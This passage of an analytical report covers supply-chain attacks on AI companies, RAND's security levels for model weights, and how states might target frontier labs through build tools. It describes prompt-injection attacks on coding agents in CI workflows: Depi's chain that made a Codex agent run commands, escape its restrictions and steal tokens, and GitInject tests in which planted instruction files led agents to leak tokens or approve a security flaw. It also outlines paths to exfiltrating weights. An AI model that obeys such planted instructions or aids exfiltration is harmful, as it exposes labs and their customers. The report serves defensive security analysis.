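| Did they enter a system that manages its code? | Yes | Yes | Confirmed by Mistral |
| How much code did they copy? | No figure, and none from its core repositories | About 450 repositories, 5 gigabytes | Some data affected, amount unverified |
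| Did they get training code? | Research and testing environments not compromised | Yes | Unverified |
| Did they get user data? | No, for the data it manages | Not in the advertised description | No evidence of it |

TechRadar's summary presents the theft of 450 repositories as fact, but the number comes from the people selling them. The advertised size, about 5 gigabytes or 11 megabytes per repository, fits source code but is too small for the weights of a large model. Even a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The archive could still have contained a very small model, but the seller advertised code, and Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models anyway.

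On September 17, someone again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) says the code looked a lot like May's leak. If it was the same material, the second offer was a resale and shouldn't count as another breach.

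The worm poisoned hundreds of packages, including some from the automation company UiPath and the search software project OpenSearch, so it didn't single out Mistral. After the worm had reached Mistral, somebody chose to offer the company's code for sale. But Grafana Labs, which isn't an AI lab, also faced a ransom demand after the TanStack attack. The attackers may simply have tried to profit from any company whose credentials still worked.

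The asking price is also low for an AI lab's secrets, although TeamPCP seems to have been bad at making money in general. Austin Larsen, a threat researcher at Google, estimated that it had earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars from extortion, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026).

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported on April 2, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that the company had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack in March.

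A contractor like this can expose several labs at once, much as a shared build tool does. It may need to know what a lab wants its next model to learn in order to prepare training data. Attackers who breach the contractor could find that out without entering the lab's own systems.

Reports that Mercor's attackers obtained AI labs' training data are unconfirmed, according to Nolan. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain workplace messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples would show that someone had extensive access to Mercor's systems, but they don't establish that the attackers had any lab's training data.

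Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor going while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and Anthropic had not yet commented. None of this suggests that the attackers got into a lab's own systems through Mercor.

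Mercor's description of itself as one victim among thousands is probably fair, although the company had an interest in presenting itself that way. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available to anyone, and nothing published suggests that the code checked for Mercor. Lapsus$ then selected Mercor for extortion. Both the value of the labs' secrets and Mercor's $10 billion valuation may have influenced that choice.

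Build-tool attacks may have had a more serious consequence. In April, members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Davies (2026) reports that they got in through a third-party vendor. Halborn, a security company, appears to connect this episode to the Mercor hack in its account of that hack. If that is right, a compromised build tool indirectly helped outsiders use a lab's restricted model. However, one company's blog post is weak evidence for such an important link, and access to a model doesn't include access to its weights.

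### Unfinished weights at Fireworks AI

The closest known case to a theft of model weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. One group broke into the company's systems twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the group as well known and financially motivated. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the data the group accessed included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

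Fireworks did not name those customers. They may have been companies adapting existing models for their own use, and no public evidence indicates that a frontier lab was among them.

On present evidence, the case also doesn't belong with the build-tool attacks. The intruders first used stolen internal credentials to read keys and tokens stored for model evaluation jobs. Later they reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that hosted those machines. Nobody has explained publicly how they got the first credentials, so a compromised build tool remains possible.

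David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that a key Fireworks held for Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave attackers access to a store of records from coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace. An attacker can therefore interfere with a lab's product without breaking into the lab.

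Fireworks' dealings with Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, also give reason for caution about early assurances from other companies. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a set of its data. According to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Notion AI*, the first analysis suggested that the set contained only artificial test data. Six days later, Fireworks confirmed that a further set was involved, and Notion found real users' conversations in it. OpenAI issued its TanStack statement after two days, and Mistral closed its investigation after three.

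### Have attackers chosen a lab?

In the known cases where people singled out AI labs, they used routes other than shared build tools. In September 2026, security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to help them combine two flaws, get into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the company's internal code repositories. *Comment Claude Opus 5 a aidé des chercheurs à accéder aux dépôts* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes OpenAI as their intended target. The forum members who used Mythos presumably wanted that specific model. Anthropic has also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026). That would have involved collecting the model's answers without taking its weights.

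According to the same OECD page, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. No attacker targeted Anthropic in that case, but a release mistake can expose as much as a theft.

TeamPCP seems to have looked for tools with many users and useful credentials more than for ways to reach the AI industry. Besides LiteLLM, it attacked Trivy and Checkmarx, which serve software companies of every kind, and its victims included the European Commission. It may still have picked LiteLLM because AI companies use it, without caring which of them it reached. This would help explain why Mercor was among the victims.

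The kind of attack most likely to have been aimed at a lab would probably not appear in the public record. If code acted only inside OpenAI's builds, nobody else would have had a theft to notice. But Mon Guide Finance reports that an analyst from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, infiltrated TeamPCP as early as March 2026. The analyst was one of about a dozen people in the group's internal chat and had access to the server where it kept stolen credentials. The chat messages could show whether the group ever discussed going after OpenAI or Mistral before the companies' credentials turned up.

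## Whether a state attacker would choose a frontier lab this way

Nobody has publicly documented a state singling out a frontier AI lab through a build tool, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The research organisation RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

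Whether a state would attack a frontier lab this way depends on what it could gain from the lab's builds and whether it could get the same thing more easily another way. A secret stolen from a build could bring an attacker quite close to the lab's source code and products, but model weights should be much harder to reach.

### What a lab's build secrets could open

| Secret | What it could open | What the thief would still need |
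|---|---|---|
| A token that can read code | Source code and the research ideas in it | Time to copy it |
| A signing key | The ability to make malware look like the lab's software | A way to deliver the malware |
| Permission to publish packages | The computers of everyone who installs them | Code that nobody notices |
| A cloud key | Whatever that account can reach | An account with broad permissions |
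| A credential for training or evaluation jobs | Possibly machines that load a model | A way to copy the weights out |

The incidents at OpenAI and Mistral show that the first three kinds of access can be within reach of malware at a lab. The last two rows are inferences from how software companies generally use builds. No lab has reported losing weights this way.

Source code may be the easiest of these to take. *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fast-growing monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) points out that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so anyone who can read one directory can read the rest. OpenAI has since built its own system for storing code, which may have finer controls.

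Stolen code can also be valuable without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, examines how to protect the techniques that make AI systems better. A few lines of code can convey one of these techniques. Labs can't lock the techniques away as they can a file of weights, because they also appear in documents, messages and researchers' memories. A state with its own AI programme might rather have the method for training the next model than a copy of the current one.

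An attacker might also get to the weights without logging in to the machines that hold them. The servers that answer users' questions load the weights, and they run software produced by a build. Someone who altered that software during the build could get the lab to install malicious code on those servers. The 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND assessed include attacking through code that a lab incorporates into its own software. This is probably the most worrying path from a build to the weights, but it works only if the malicious code gets through the lab's checks and can then send the weights out.

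### Barriers between a build and the weights

RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. A lab at one level should also have the protections of the levels below it. The table gives examples of what RAND expects at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protecting weights | Controlling outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights where possible | Check a program's reputation before using it |
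| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keep weights only on servers | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Allow access only through restricted software, with approval from more than one person | Keep an inventory and hold suppliers to the lab's own standard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolate storage and limit its output in hardware | Run only approved programs and require evidence of how all software was built |
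| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Cut storage off from outside networks, except for models in use | Use only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |

"A state attacker" could mean two very different operations, one at SL4 and one at SL5. According to RAND, the most capable states can carry out SL4-type attacks more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their best people and methods for a handful of targets. Build-tool attacks could belong to either class. A lab at SL3 is not prepared for either, though it should be able to stop a criminal group like TeamPCP.

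RAND's requirement for provenance, or evidence of how software was built, would not be enough by itself. The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, so a lab that checked only provenance would have accepted them. RAND also expects four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, partly because it assumes that a state will know of flaws that nobody else has found.

A model's size also makes it harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If hardware limited everything leaving the storage system to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 200 days. The code that TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral was about 1/400 the size of such a model.

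The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. A limit is hardest to set for a popular model, because the lab has to send out large amounts of text all day and a thief might hide data in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking what a model sends out, with the aim of stretching the time needed for a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

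This assumes that labs keep the weights behind the barriers. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A lab that did so would fall short of SL2, however well it guarded its data centre. Nothing suggests that the two OpenAI devices infected in the TanStack attack held weights, but the same malware on a laptop that did would have had far fewer barriers to get past.

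### Published commitments and actual security

Frontier labs publish policies that tie their security to how dangerous their models are. Anthropic and OpenAI both issued early versions in 2023. In 2024, RAND found that such policies often named the kinds of attacker a lab should be able to stop but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. RAND proposed its own security levels partly to fill that gap.

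These policies are commitments, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether the barriers are working. Even specific promises can take time to carry out. OpenAI was delayed in protecting employees' devices after the Axios attack, for example, though that delay is weak evidence of how well the company protects its weights.

RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, labs may need defences designed to stop states in order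 to stop criminals too.

### Why a state might choose a lab

The simplest reason for a state to target a frontier lab is the value of its model weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief with the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

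This argument depends on three assumptions: the state can't get something nearly as good legally, it has enough computing power to use what it steals, and the weights stay valuable even though labs replace their models often. None of these is certain, but even a short-lived advantage might be very useful to a military or intelligence agency.

The labour cost that discourages criminals should matter less to a large state. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and notes that states reuse the tools and access they have already paid for. One more attack can therefore cost a state far less than it would cost an outsider.

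Labs also make some of an attacker's research easy by publishing code, because a public repository's workflow files list the actions its builds use. The attacker who reached Coinbase exploited a dependency that anyone could see in a public project. But private workflows don't reveal their dependencies, and the workflows for systems that train or serve a lab's best models are unlikely to be public. The case that a state attacker would use this method is therefore much stronger for a lab's public products than for its model weights.

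A lab can also be worth attacking because of who installs its software. Developers download OpenAI's Codex package, a coding agent, millions of times a month. A coding agent often has access to its user's code and can run commands, so a tampered version could be very useful to a spy trying to enter other companies. The spy wouldn't need the lab's model weights for this. The intruders who breached SolarWinds similarly used its software to reach a small number of its customers.

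### How close Depi got to a Codex release

In November 2026 two researchers at Depi, a security company, described a possible way to publish a malicious version of Codex. Codex's public repository had a workflow that used a Codex agent to label bug reports. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by submitting a report, and the agent received the report's text.

In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how they used that text to make the agent run commands, then escaped the restrictions on the agent and stole the job's tokens. An attacker might have used these tokens to plant a file in a cache that a more powerful build would load, and might then have published a package under OpenAI's name. The TanStack attacker had also used a poisoned cache.

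*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Depi never showed it could release a malicious Codex, although its researchers say the flaw gave them control over the publishing pipeline for the official package. Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment. It tested the escape with an agent that was allowed to write files, while OpenAI's public configuration gave the agent read-only access. GitHub had also begun in June to restrict how untrusted jobs could write to caches, which may have blocked a later step.

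OpenAI fixed the configuration after Depi reported it. The public workflow now calls a model that has no tools for running commands. OpenAI paid an initial $1,000 reward and was still considering the final amount in mid-November. Antipov found no confirmed infection of the official package, and Codex users didn't need to install a fix.

Depi's work is good evidence that outsiders can find a serious weakness in a lab's public builds. The company's automated platform flagged the workflow before anyone examined it by hand, and a state could build a similar tool. But Depi's work is not evidence that a state was looking for such a weakness. The attack route it found led towards OpenAI's customers, and there is no sign that it connected to the lab's model weights.

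### Attacks on AI agents in build jobs

Other projects use labs' agents in much the same way. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that referred to Google's equivalent.

They tested eleven attacks on workflows from those three companies and from Cline, another maker of coding agents. For each run, they created a temporary GitHub repository, submitted the malicious content and checked what the agent had done. At least one serious attack succeeded against each company's workflow.

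How an attack reached the agent mattered a great deal. Agents often resisted malicious instructions in the text of a proposed change. But the attacker could instead submit them in the kind of file that projects use for an agent's standing instructions. The workflow copied this file onto the runner, and the agent's software loaded it as though the project's owner had written it. The researchers tried two such attacks on each model, one to steal a token and one to make the agent overlook a security flaw.

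| Company | Failed both instruction-file attacks | Resisted both |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | None |

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test resisted attacks that had worked on older ones, but the newest Google model resisted neither attack. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is more informative than Anthropic's, which may partly reflect that Opus belongs to a more capable line of models than Sonnet and Haiku.

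Five runs of each attack are also too few to show that a model is safe. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that a model which resisted all five could still fail as often as 43% of the time. If it failed 10% of the time, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Somebody might notice the first few attempts, though, if they were made against a closely watched public repository.

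Projects can reduce the risk without waiting for better models. With one setting, the step that copies the code no longer leaves its token on the runner. That setting reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six, and the agent could still do all five of its ordinary tasks. Adding limits on the agent's tools and removing instruction files reduced successful attacks to two, but the agent could do only four of the tasks. Also refusing outsiders' contributions stopped all nine attacks, but left the agent able to do only three tasks.

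A state may be more interested in the attack that made an agent overlook a flaw than in the one that stole a token. In one test, Claude approved a subtle weakness in a security check when the malicious file was present, though it had flagged the same weakness when the file was absent. A spy might use this to get a hidden flaw into a lab's product. That assumes the lab lets an AI reviewer decide on outside contributions without a person checking them, and these tests don't show that any lab does.

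### Cheaper ways into a lab

A state that wants a lab's source code may not need its build tools. On July 25, 2026, researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal monorepo less than 72 hours after finding their first flaw. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that they broke into OpenAI's public forum through its image uploads. A flaw in the company's sign-in system then let them take over the accounts of employees who had used the forum. One of those employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's code.

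The researchers proposed one harmless change to prove they had got in, then stopped without reading the code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, puts the AI costs of their wider research, which covered several other companies, at under $3,000. That figure excludes the time of three skilled people, but a state could easily pay for that too.

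This is the best evidence against the idea that a state would need to breach a build tool, at least to steal code. It is weaker evidence about stealing model weights, because the researchers didn't test how much further they could go. OpenAI has also closed that route, so the argument holds only if a state could find another that takes as few resources. That seems likely, given how many flaws a large company's software contains.

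A state can also use an insider, by bribing or threatening an employee or getting its own candidate hired. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND considers them one of the biggest dangers for a lab at SL2. These assessments are based on expert judgement, not a count of thefts. An insider may already have approval to use the weights, and so could avoid several barriers that would stop malware in a build. But recruiting someone can take a long time and go wrong, and a remote attack through shared software is easier to deny.

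A state could also combine routes against a top-priority target. It could recruit an employee while its hackers looked for flaws, and use code stolen from a build to work out where the lab keeps its weights. Easier routes make a build-tool attack less necessary, but it could still be one part of a larger operation.

### When copying the weights would waste the access

A spy with secret access to a lab's builds could lose that access for good if discovered, and a transfer of 2 terabytes is much easier to spot than a few gigabytes of code. The spy might do better to stay hidden, as the SolarWinds intruders did, and read the code for each new model as researchers wrote it.

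This argument assumes that the lab watches for large transfers and that the attacker expects to keep the access. If either assumption is wrong, copying the weights at once becomes more attractive.

Neither of OpenAI's incidents led to a reported theft of weights. This is only weak evidence that the separation between builds and weights has held so far, because nothing suggests that the attackers were after weights. The Fireworks AI breach shows that intruders can reach unfinished weights at an AI company, though it isn't known to have involved a frontier lab's models or a build tool.

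### Stealing weights and tampering with products

A state would probably find build tools more useful for stealing a lab's code or tampering with its products than for taking its weights directly. Code is small and sits close to the builds, although the Hacktron case suggests a state could get it in other ways. Build tools offer the clearest advantage for tampering, because the build turns a lab's code into the software its customers trust.

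An attacker needs only read access to steal code, but tampering usually requires changing something the lab releases. Plumb notes that GitHub can require reviews before anyone merges new code, so someone who steals a developer's access may be able to read everything but change very little. An attacker who controls the build can sometimes avoid those reviews. At both SolarWinds and TanStack, the malicious code entered during the build, after the stage when reviewers would have looked for it.

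A state that tampered with a product would still have good reason to choose its victims carefully. A malicious version of Codex that acted only inside a few government agencies or defence companies might go undetected for much longer than one that stole from every developer. The lab would then be the shared tool through which the state reached selected customers.

RAND's security levels cover the theft of weights but not this danger, because RAND deliberately excluded tampering from its 2024 work. A lab could keep its weights on an isolated network with very few approved users and still send its customers a malicious update, because the systems that release its apps have to connect to the outside world.
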